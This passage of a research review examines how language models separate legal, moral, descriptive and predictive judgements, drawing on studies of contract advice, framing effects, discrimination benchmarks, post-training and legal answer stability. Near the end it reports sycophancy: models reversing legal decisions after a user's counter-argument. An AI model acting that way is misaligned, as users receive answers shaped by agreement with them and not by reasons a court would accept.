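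The studies also used different models and prompts, so the type of task is only one of several possible explanations. A better experiment would vary only the legal standard and the customer's character. In every version, the ferry company could leave its faulty chatbot running for a month, and the customer could be either a struggling parent or a rude millionaire. Half the versions would include a regulation requiring companies to withdraw a faulty chatbot within seven days, and the other half would require only reasonable care. If the customer's character affected the answers only under reasonable care, that would be strong evidence that the type of task explains the difference.

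Sometimes the law permits two courses of action, and a model has to choose between them on other grounds. Suppose a seller has promised goods to one buyer, then gets a better offer and can afford to compensate the first buyer in full. If the seller breaks the promise and pays, economists call it an efficient breach. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to do this. When the user was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

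The two models could give opposite advice without either misstating the law. Courts in English-speaking countries usually order a party who breaks a contract to pay damages rather than perform it. GPT-5's advice would suit Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the legal consequences of his actions. Claude's fits the moral view that people should keep their promises even when breaking them would be profitable. The seller may take "you should honour the contract" as a statement of what the law requires, even though another model would have given the opposite advice under the same law.

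### Responsibility and its consequences

A model can judge that someone is responsible for a harm and still deny that they should bear the consequences. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) reports this pattern in medical cases. In its main vignette, two patients need the same kidney. One has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet that may have contributed to the illness, and the other does not. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 set-ups.

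On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated responsibility for the unhealthy behaviour at 4.42 on average, and models rated it at 4.43. But most people gave the kidney to the patient without the unhealthy habit, while models overwhelmingly preferred to choose at random and described deciding by behaviour as unfair. Extended reasoning generally led models to assign more responsibility, but it did not bring their choice of patient any closer to people's.

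The wording of the question also affected the models' answers. Models were much less likely to call the patient "at fault" for missing out on the kidney than "responsible" for it, while people's answers showed no comparable change. Models were also more lenient than people when the patient had no access to information about the health risks.

The models' position is consistent. Someone can believe that smokers are responsible for smoking and still think that hospitals should treat them equally, because a claim about who deserves treatment needs a further moral premise. Many doctors hold that medicine should not punish patients for their habits, and the models may have learned this view from medical writing. The models still expressed it when they reasoned at greater length, which suggests that it was more than a careless first answer.

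Hosseini and colleagues did not test a legal framing. If models showed the same reluctance on legal questions, they might tell a customer that the company was responsible for the loss but understate its liability. Or they might apply the legal rule without hesitation, as GPT-4o did in the war crimes case. Researchers could test this by asking models about the same injury twice, once about who deserves to bear the cost and once about damages under a stated law.

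### How the telling changes the verdict

Models' moral verdicts also depend on how someone tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 disputes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They had a model rewrite each story in several ways without changing the conflict. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided who was at fault.

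Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is about as often as the models changed their verdicts when they judged the same story again (4% to 13%). Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. The narrator either told the story in the first person without the forum's usual language, or became "the main person" in a third-person account. Verdicts were most likely to change in disputes where the model had originally blamed nobody.

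Small additions could also push the verdict in a particular direction. Models were more likely to blame narrators who mentioned that other people blamed them, or who admitted that they had behaved this way before. Models also often blamed narrators more when they insisted they had done nothing wrong. An admission of past behaviour might be evidence about character, but other people's opinions are weaker evidence of who was at fault.

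The format of the question had an even greater effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions at all. Verdicts matched across the structured formats only 67.6% of the time, and across all three formats compared 35.7% of the time. The second figure probably exaggerates the instability, because models replied freely in the format without instructions and another model then sorted their replies into categories. Two people who sorted a sample of the replies by hand agreed only 66% of the time.

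In the case of the customer who lost money on a chatbot's advice, a model might reach different moral verdicts on the same events if the account read "I trusted them and they misled me" rather than "a customer relied on an inaccurate statement". The forum's disputes are about families, friends and neighbours, so the experiment does not show whether legal conclusions change as easily, though models' readings of legal texts can also be unstable. If a model's legal conclusion stayed the same in both versions but its moral verdict changed, that would be another reason to state the two in separate sentences.

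### Whether models think law depends on morality

A model that favoured natural law might also let moral considerations into its legal answers more than a positivist model would. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models' stated views on the philosophical dispute between positivism and natural law predict their decisions in cases.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models keep legal and moral judgement apart, but it tests whether they can recognise judges' views. Ten models read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, starting with whether the opinion treats law as inherently connected to morality or, as positivists do, as conceptually separate from it. Three people with legal training answered the same questions and agreed with one another 69% of the time. The leading models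 agreed with these people almost as often. These models can therefore identify a positivist argument about as well as a trained reader can, but the experiment doesn't show whether they reason like positivists themselves.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether knowing a judge's philosophy helps to predict their decisions. For each of 110 cases, a model predicted the answers of two judges on opposite sides, without knowing their names. When it had only the facts and the legal question, it had the same information about both judges and had to give the same answer for each, so it scored exactly 50%. Adding a profile of each judge's views, which the model had compiled from earlier opinions, raised average accuracy to 62%. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 71%.

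A profile containing only the judge's view on law and morality also improved the predictions on average, as did 12 of the other 13 views when each was used alone. Some of the improvement may come from information about the judge's politics, since one question was about whether the judge's reasoning was conservative or liberal. Without that question, the predictions still improved by about 10 percentage points, although a judge's views on equality or government power could also reflect their politics.

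Testing a model's own philosophy of law would require cases where law and morality conflict, such as one based on the German woman who reported her husband for insulting Hitler. Researchers would ask a model whether an evil statute can be valid law, then ask it in a separate session whether she had acted lawfully, and repeat this with many other cases. They would also have to specify which country's law applies and at what date, because some constitutions make moral principles part of the law.

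A model's stated view of what law is might predict very little about how it judges cases. Posner warns that the reasons a model gives for a decision may not be what produced it, and the same could be true of its account of law. In Almeida and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's ratings of whether someone had broken a rule depended partly on whether the rule had a good purpose. GPT-4 might have given the same ratings even if it had first said that law and morality are separate.

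## Experiments on describing what happens and prescribing what should happen

A customer who asks "Will the ferry company refund me?" wants a descriptive claim, about what happens or is likely to happen. One who asks "Should the ferry company refund me?" wants a normative claim, about what ought to happen. "Yes, because its chatbot misled you" sounds like a good answer to both questions, but it may be right only for the second, because companies don't always pay what they should. The experiments on sympathy and fairness tested whether moral considerations affect models' legal answers. Other researchers have tested whether such considerations also affect models' descriptions and predictions.

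### Predicting a decision and making one

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Normative-Descriptive Calibration Benchmark, a set of 697 invented scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. "Calibration" here means that a model adjusts its answer to the kind of question, not that its confidence matches its accuracy. Each scenario involves two people with identical records who differ in race, and often also in gender, age or class. In one scenario, a judge in Portland sentences two men for loitering. Both have full-time jobs, no criminal record and the same recommended fine, but one is young and white and the other is older and Black.

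The researchers asked each model what sentence each man was most likely to get and, in a separate prompt, what sentence each should get. Claude Opus 4.8 then classified every answer as treating the two people equally or favouring one of them. One researcher classified 720 of the answers without seeing Claude's classifications and agreed with 98.8% of them.

The benchmark has three measures. The Normative Engagement Rate (NER) is the share of "should" questions on which the model treats both people equally. The Normative Leakage Rate (NLR) is the share of "likely" questions on which it does the same. Normative–Descriptive Separation (NDS) is the difference between them:

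NDS = NER − NLR = (equal "should" answers ÷ all "should" answers) − (equal "likely" answers ÷ all "likely" answers)

In an invented example, a model answers both questions about 100 scenarios. It decides to treat the two people equally in 90 scenarios and predicts equal treatment in 20, so its NER is 0.90, its NLR is 0.20 and its NDS is +0.70. A second model also decides on equal treatment in 90 scenarios but predicts it in 85, so its NDS is +0.05. The two models' decisions look equally fair, but the second model predicts very little discrimination.

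In 255 of the scenarios, nearly all about hiring or housing, only one person can get the job or the flat. The "should" prompt for these scenarios ended with an instruction to select one candidate, so a model could give an equal answer only by refusing to choose. Bhargava and colleagues also ran the test without that instruction. The NDS figures in the table are averages across the six subject areas.

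| Model | NDS with the instruction | NDS without it | NER in single-choice scenarios with the instruction | NER in single-choice scenarios without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
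| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.5's NER was negative partly because it followed instructions. When the prompt told it to pick someone, it did about half the time, and each pick lowered its NER. Without the instruction, it never picked anyone, and its NER rose to just above zero.

GPT-5.5 predicted equal sentences in every criminal justice scenario, while Claude Opus 4.6 predicted them in only 5%. Both models recommended equal sentences every time, so asking the models only what should happen would have shown no difference between them.

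It is less clear that GPT-5.5's predictions are worse. If judges gave the Black defendant a harsher sentence in 20% of such cases, a lighter one in 5% and the same one in 75%, "the same sentence" would be the most likely outcome, and a model that always predicted a harsher one would be wrong four times out of five. It would still get a higher NDS than a model that always predicted the same sentence, because NDS rises when a model predicts a difference, whether or not the prediction is accurate. Some of the predicted differences also went against the usual pattern of discrimination. In education, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-32B more often predicted a better outcome for the person from the disadvantaged group.

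A model can also have an NDS near zero when its predictions and decisions often differ. In 21% of scenarios, Qwen3-32B distinguished between the two people only when predicting, and in another 15% it did so only when deciding. These differences nearly cancel out, though together they affect more than a third of the scenarios.

### The effects of order and wording

When models had to choose between two equally qualified people, they tended to choose whoever came first. The person from the advantaged group always came first in the main runs, so Bhargava and colleagues repeated every scenario with the order reversed. They scored each choice as +1 if it favoured the advantaged person and −1 if it favoured the other, then averaged the scores, leaving out equal answers.

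In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.68 when the advantaged person came first and −0.91 when the other person did. Half the sum of these figures, about −0.11, measures the effect of the candidates' backgrounds, and half the difference, about +0.80, measures the effect of their position. Sonnet therefore leaned slightly against the advantaged group and strongly preferred the first person listed, although the main run alone would have made it look biased towards the advantaged group. All six models showed both tendencies in hiring.

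Order had less effect on NDS. No model's average moved by more than 0.15, and the ranking stayed the same. Still, a model asked to choose between two parties, as in "Who should bear the loss, the company or the customer?", might answer differently if their order were reversed. The effect is probably smaller when the parties' positions differ in other ways.

A small change in wording also mattered in a simpler version of the test, which had 20 scenarios per subject. When the descriptive question asked what each person "does get" in the real world, instead of what they were "most likely to get", GPT-OSS 120B's average NDS fell from +0.51 to +0.06 because the model gave many more equal answers. Removing "should" from the normative question changed each model's average by less than 0.03, probably because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision-maker.

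People's own questions are often vaguer than this. "Who pays when a chatbot gives bad advice?" could be about what usually happens, what the law provides or what would be fair. The scores show how well models separate prediction from judgement when a prompt indicates which one is needed, so they may overstate how well models do this in ordinary conversation.

### Equal treatment as the right answer

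Bhargava and colleagues consider equal treatment the right answer to the "should" questions because the two people have the same qualifications. They acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action may think the decision-maker should favour the disadvantaged person, but argue that NDS is meaningful on either view.

That seems too generous, because a model can separate prediction from judgement perfectly and still have an NDS of zero. A model that always predicts that the employer will hire the advantaged person and always recommends hiring the other one has an NER and an NLR of zero, which makes its NDS zero. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured one person in its prediction and the other in its decision in 16% of scenarios, and none of those reversals raised its NDS.

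The benchmark also doesn't test legal doctrine. Most of the unequal treatment in these scenarios would be both unfair and illegal in the United States, so an answer that treats people equally could come from discrimination law or from a moral view. To separate the two, researchers would need cases where law and fairness differ, such as a landlord who rejects a tenant for supporting a rival football team, which is unfair but usually lawful. They could then ask what the landlord is likely to do, what he should do and what the law allows.

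### Models before and after post-training

GPT-5.5's predictions of equal treatment may come from post-training, which rewards answers that raters approve of. The benchmark can't be used to test this because it includes no model from before post-training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of models, each pair being a developer's model before and after post-training, though it covers games and not discrimination.

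In one of the games Shapira and colleagues used, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. They gave each model the rules and the conversation up to the point where a human player had to accept or reject an offer. They compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "accept" and "reject" as the next word, and measured how closely these tracked people's decisions. In each pair of models, the one with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor, and they excluded pairs in which neither model predicted people well.

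| Type of decision | Wins for the model before post-training | Wins for the model after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding over several rounds whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price over several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Similar games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

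Post-training made models worse at predicting human decisions in games with several rounds, which covered 10,050 decisions, and better at predicting one-off choices. The same reversal occurred within bargaining games, where the post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 on first-round predictions but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not help. With that prompt, the models from before post-training still won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation, so explicitly asking for a description may not be enough to get an accurate one.

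Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who have dealt with each other for several rounds bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, while raters reward answers that are cooperative and fair. In the standard mathematical model of training on ratings, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward for the answer and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose a model gives "accept" a 60% chance and "reject" 40%, and the reward for "accept" is higher by exactly β. Training multiplies the odds of "accept" by about 2.7, which raises its probability to about 80%. If 40% of people reject such offers, the new prediction overstates how many accept. But a shift of the same size in every situation would barely change the correlations used to choose the winning model, so the distortion must vary from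 one situation to another.

"Normative" also covers two different standards in this explanation: what raters approve of, and the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few raters would call cooperative. Models' predictions for one-off games had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium after post-training, compared with 0.28 before. The results are strong evidence that post-training changes how models describe people, but weaker evidence that it makes those descriptions more moral. Textbooks also discuss one-off games at length, so post-training may just strengthen textbook answers.

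If the pattern holds outside games, a model may predict too reasonable a reply when a customer asks how the ferry company will respond to her third angry email. Shapira and colleagues could test only models that developers release in versions from both before and after post-training, which excludes GPT-5.5 and Claude. Running the discrimination scenarios on such pairs would show more directly whether post-training makes models predict equal treatment.

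### Moral content, judgement and the word "morally"

Models may also confuse different kinds of judgement if they use the same internal components for them. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested whether the components that affect moral answers respond to moral content, to judgements of any kind or just to the word "morally". They used 14 fairly small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

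The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two. One moral pair is "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involve manners (greeting or avoiding your host at a party), prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), taste or evidence. Another group describes good and bad things or situations without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

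The experiment focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The researchers gave a model the prompt "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" and measured how much more probability it gave to words like "right" than to words like "wrong". They then replaced one head's output with its output for the same prompt with "comforting" in place of "mocking", and measured how much this difference in probability changed. They had already used other prompts to pick out ten heads in each model that seemed to specialise in moral answers.

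Those heads were not specialised for morality. Their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about manners, prudence, taste and evidence (a ratio of 1.00), and slightly smaller for moral pairs when the prompt left out the word "morally" (0.90). On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an established moral benchmark, removing the heads still eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' ratings of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for removing ten random heads. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads were also just as important when something good or bad merely happened to a person, so they seem to handle evaluation in general.

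Liga and colleagues also studied features, which are patterns of activity that a second, separately trained network picks out inside a model. In the smallest Llama model, 91 features appeared to detect moral content. Replacing "morally" with "typically" at the end of moral prompts lowered these features' average activity from 0.150 to 0.007. Adding "morally" to neutral prompts raised it from 0.001 to 0.096. A developer who used these features to flag moral claims would probably miss a moral claim phrased as law, such as "the company is liable because it took advantage of you".

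Models can usually tell the standards apart, even though the standards share components. When the models were given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", 81% to 92% of the time they gave the highest probability to the standard that human raters had chosen. A model may therefore have the information to label a moral verdict correctly and still not use it. The five standards did not include law, so it is still unknown whether legal verdicts rely on the same heads.

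### "Must" and "may"

English makes it easier to confuse description with prescription because words like "must" and "may" are used for both. "The company must repay you" states an obligation, while "the company must have known" expresses a conclusion from evidence. "The court may award damages" can mean that the court has the power to do so or that it might.

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning about obligation and permission with reasoning about knowledge and possibility. They tested whether five models, including GPT-4o, could determine if one statement follows from another. In the standard logic of obligation, anything you must do is also something you may do, since otherwise you would have to do something forbidden. The matching rule about knowledge is that anything certain is also possible.

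GPT-4o failed to apply the rule about obligation to this pair:

- Premise: "You must take care of your health."
- Conclusion: "You can choose to take care of your health."

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it took the premise to mean that looking after your health is necessary and the conclusion to mean that it is optional, so it answered that the conclusion does not follow. The benchmark counts this as an error because it treats "can choose to" as expressing permission. But in ordinary English, "you can choose to" suggests that you can also choose not to, which the premise rules out. GPT-4o's answer is reasonable on that reading.

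Ozeki and colleagues found better evidence of inconsistency by reversing the rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The reversed rule, that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory, is logically equivalent. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered every question about the reversed rule correctly but only 57% of those about the original. Its score on the original rule rose to 82% when the prompt included one example of each type of inference. Ozeki and colleagues attribute many of the errors to how the questions express permission, so those errors may have more to do with vocabulary than with logic.

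GPT-4o showed no general weakness in reasoning about obligations. On simple inferences without examples, it scored 84% on obligation and permission, and 94% on knowledge and possibility. With examples, it scored 97% and 92% respectively. It was also more accurate on obligations when it had to combine two premises. Its accuracy depended more clearly on whether the statements matched common sense. Without examples, it got 94% of the simple inferences about obligation right when they did, but 72% when they contradicted it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children." A model might make similar mistakes when it applies a law that most people would find surprising.

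These models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better. The test also kept the two kinds of question separate, so it doesn't show whether a model can tell if "may" in a sentence about a court means possibility or permission.

### Learning what is right from what people choose

Developers often train models on people's choices between answers. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a model cannot learn what is right from this kind of data alone because, as Hume argued, facts alone do not imply an "ought". Suppose a rater prefers "The company should refund you" to "The law gives you no claim". The rater may believe that the company owes a refund, or may have misread the question, felt sorry for the customer or gone along with what other people think. The recorded choice is the same in each case. More choices would show more precisely what raters prefer, but not whether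 they are right to prefer it.

The best reply is that developers can assume a moral framework and use people's choices to fill in the details, rather than derive values from the data alone. For example, they might assume that a good answer is one that informed and impartial people would endorse, then collect choices from people who meet that description. Spizzirri answers that the problem remains, because the framework is itself a moral commitment. He particularly objects to assuming that one numerical scale can represent everything people value, since liberty and equality, for instance, may have no common measure.

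His answer is right about where the moral premise comes from, but it doesn't defeat the reply. Every moral argument needs a moral premise, and developers who state theirs openly have done what Hume asked for. The objection to a single scale applies only to one framework, and developers could choose another. The argument also doesn't show that a trained model's moral claims are false. Children learn much of their morality from what other people say and do, and some of what they learn is right. The argument does show that raters' preference for an answer is not a moral reason for it. A model that tells a customer "most people would say the company owes you a refund" has described public opinion but hasn't given a reason why the company should pay.

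### Caring about harm and applying a rule

Tests of moral reasoning can conflate opinions and reasons in the same way. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two things that such tests might measure. The value problem is to predict how the members of some population would judge a moral question. The norm problem is to give a judgement and justify it from the principles of a stated moral theory, applied to the relevant features of the case. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other, for example by matching public opinion without being able to justify any verdict, or by applying a theory correctly and reaching a conclusion that most people reject.

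Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers often measure values and then report the results as evidence about norms. Many use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind people's moral intuitions, such as care, fairness and loyalty. A high score for care shows that a model treats harm as important, but not which actions it would recommend in response. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both care about harm and still disagree about what to do, because the utilitarian would add up the harm to everyone affected, while the Kantian would refuse to use one person merely as a means to help others.

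In the chatbot case, a model could recognise that the customer's loss matters and still choose a poor principle for deciding who should bear it, or misapply a good one. A test that only measures concern about harm would miss both errors.

Kierans and colleagues reviewed nine representative benchmarks and found none that combined a shared set of norms, an assessment of the model's reasoning and a test of whether it notices the morally relevant facts. They propose that experts write out what each major moral theory implies in many cases. That would make it easier to check whether a model has applied a theory correctly, but it wouldn't settle which theory to apply. Some philosophers also doubt that good moral judgement consists of deriving verdicts from principles.

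The criticism also applies to the discrimination scenarios, where the prompts asked for a short answer and the scoring ignored any reasons. A model that recommends the same sentence for both defendants may be applying a principle of equal treatment, or it may have learned to avoid distinguishing between people of different races. GPT-5.5 both recommended and predicted equal sentences every time, so its recommendations are weak evidence that it was applying a principle about what judges should do.

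## Experiments on beliefs, forecasts and expressed confidence

Suppose a tenant writes to a chatbot, "I believe my landlord broke the law by keeping my deposit. Will I get it back?" A careful reply treats the breach as her belief, since no court has found one. It also mentions any disagreement among lawyers about the rule that applies, and presents any answer about getting the money back as a forecast. Researchers have tested models on beliefs, contested law and forecasts, but mostly in separate experiments, and some of the questions were very different from a dispute over a deposit.

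### What the user believes

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In some tasks the model judges whether a statement is true, and in others it identifies what somebody believes, whether or not the belief is true. In one of the belief tasks, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes because the user has just stated the belief.

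The journal version of the study came out in November 2025 and covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 averaged about 91% accuracy when checking both true and false statements. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, only slightly better than the 38.6% for older models. Newer models handled other people's beliefs ("Mary believes that...") far better, with accuracy only 1.6% lower when the belief was false.

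James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth and does not answer the question.

Many users would welcome the correction. It causes more trouble when the task is to record what someone thinks, as when the tenant asks for a summary of her complaint to send to a mediator. A belief can also have legal consequences. In the United Kingdom, a reasonable belief that the employer broke the law can protect a worker who reports wrongdoing, even if the belief was mistaken. A summary that replaced the belief with a correction would leave out a fact the worker's claim depends on.

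KaBLE uses only the verb "believe". *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the first-person task with 18 expressions, 1,000 statements and 10 open-weight models. It measured how much more accurate the models were when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap averaged 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14, so models did better when the statement was false. This reversal makes sense if models tend to confirm attitudes that they classify as correct, since someone who doubts a false statement is right.

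The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In 43% of a sample of answers, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the percentage of right answers about false statements, averaged over all 10 models.

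| The user's words | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking permitted | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

One sentence in the prompt made a large difference, so the models can evidently report a false belief but often judge whether it is true instead. Changing the models' internal processing was less effective. Reducing the attention Llama 3.1 8B gave to the statement while answering raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, but the same change had small, mixed or no effects in the other nine models.

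The tenant also needs to know whether she is right, so forbidding fact-checking would be a poor solution for her. A better reply would acknowledge her belief and then examine it: "You believe your landlord broke the law. Whether he did depends on where you live and why he kept the money." How confident she says she is might affect whether she gets such a reply. In the five largest models, accuracy on false statements was at least 73% when users said they were up to 80% confident, but fell by 18 to 48 points when they said they were "100% confident".

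These results may not carry over to her case, because the statements in KaBLE are clearly true or false, while the legality of her landlord's conduct may be unclear. Nguyen and Salim also tested only single exchanges and did not include closed commercial models.

KaBLE doesn't measure the opposite mistake of accepting a belief as fact, as when a model says, "Because your landlord broke the law, you can stop paying rent." *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024), an early study of invented case law, found that models often gave plausible answers to legal questions built on false premises. A tenant who asks "How much compensation do I get for my landlord's illegal deduction?" is stating a belief without saying "I believe", and a model could easily calculate a sum without asking whether the deduction was illegal.

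### Questions on which lawyers disagree

American judges often interpret a contract or statute according to its "ordinary meaning", which is how ordinary English speakers would understand it. In one insurance case, the question was whether a contractor's "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning, and suggested that the models could help because they are trained on a vast range of everyday writing.

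*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by giving 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes, each in nine formats. One format asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no?", and another reversed this to "no or yes?" Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered, whether the model disagreed that he was covered, or which of two options was correct. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a model with a stable reading of the policy would reach the same conclusion in every format.

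A model reached the same conclusion in all nine formats in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it reached the same conclusion in at least eight formats for only 68 of the 138 disputes. Even without the four formats that caused the most trouble, conclusions matched across the remaining formats in only a third of cases.

Part of this inconsistency has little to do with law. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the plain yes-or-no format. A model that nearly always answers "yes" will seem to reverse its interpretation of "landscaping" whenever the question contains "not". Most of the models were also small or had little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument was about what models learn from reading, but current chatbots are probably more consistent.

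Comparing the models' answers with people's gives a better idea of how well the models read the policies. In its best format, and with the cut-off researchers chose to suit it best, GPT-4 predicted the majority view of human participants in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. GPT-4 was still badly wrong about a sculptor who filled her bath with paint, which leaked through the floor. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of participants did.

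Models can also contradict themselves when asked exactly the same question again. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on US federal appeals in which one of the judges had dissented. Each question set out the facts and the best arguments for both sides. They asked each model every question 20 times, using settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who examined pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed because they gave the arguments different weight.

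Those models date from 2024. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used newer ones to measure how far advocacy affects a model's decision. They took 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had four models write arguments for each side. Twenty other set-ups, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different levels of reasoning, acted as judges. Each advocate appeared on either side of a case at random, so if only the merits mattered, it should have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured departures from this with a formula:

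p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases that two advocates won against each other, and n is the number of trials. If one advocate won 75 of 100 trials, p₂ would be (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won. For the most unequal pair, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, depending on the judge, so the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

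Some openness to argument is desirable, because a judge should respond to good arguments. A low score can also come from an inability to tell strong arguments from weak ones, which seems to have been the case for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. It had the lowest average score, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least affected by order and still changed 11% of its decisions.

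The tenant is likely to give a chatbot only her own side of the story. Suttle and Lillis tested something similar by asking each model to decide a case without arguments, then showing it an argument for the opposite result. GPT-5.1 switched sides in 6% to 19% of trials, and Qwen3-32B in 65% to 93%. With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11% of trials when the argument came in a fresh prompt, and in 55% when the same argument followed the model's own decision in a conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of post-trained models to agree with the user. A tenant who objects to an unwelcome answer might therefore get a more favorable one without giving the model a reason that would persuade a court.

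Calling the law settled implies that competent lawyers would give the same answer to anyone who described the same facts. If a model's answer reverses when someone swaps the parties or writes "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", the model shouldn't call the law settled, even if the answer is correct. It should give a more guarded reply, such as "I think the landlord had to return your deposit, but a court could see it differently."

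However, the consistency of a model's answers does not prove that the law is either settled or unsettled. A weak model may give conflicting answers about a 15-day deadline that no lawyer would dispute, while Claude 3.5 gave the same answer 20 times to almost nine in ten of the questions that had divided the appeal judges. "I'm not sure what the rule is" also differs from "courts disagree about the rule", because the tenant could resolve the first by looking up the statute, but the second would still leave her at risk of losing.

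### Reading past outcomes and forecasting new ones

Whether the tenant will get her money back depends partly on a decision that no judge has made yet. On Holmes's theory that law is a prophecy of what courts will do, a statement of her rights would itself be a forecast. An accurate forecast would be useful to her even if that theory is wrong. Despite its name, much of the research on "legal judgment prediction" tests something easier than forecasting a future decision.

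Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, who study legal technology, distinguish three tasks that researchers often call prediction. Outcome identification means finding who won from the full text of a judgment, including the result. Outcome categorisation means sorting past cases into wins and losses using other parts of the published judgment, such as the facts. Outcome forecasting means predicting a future decision from material available beforehand. Only forecasting would help the tenant, who has a lease, photographs and emails but no judgment yet.

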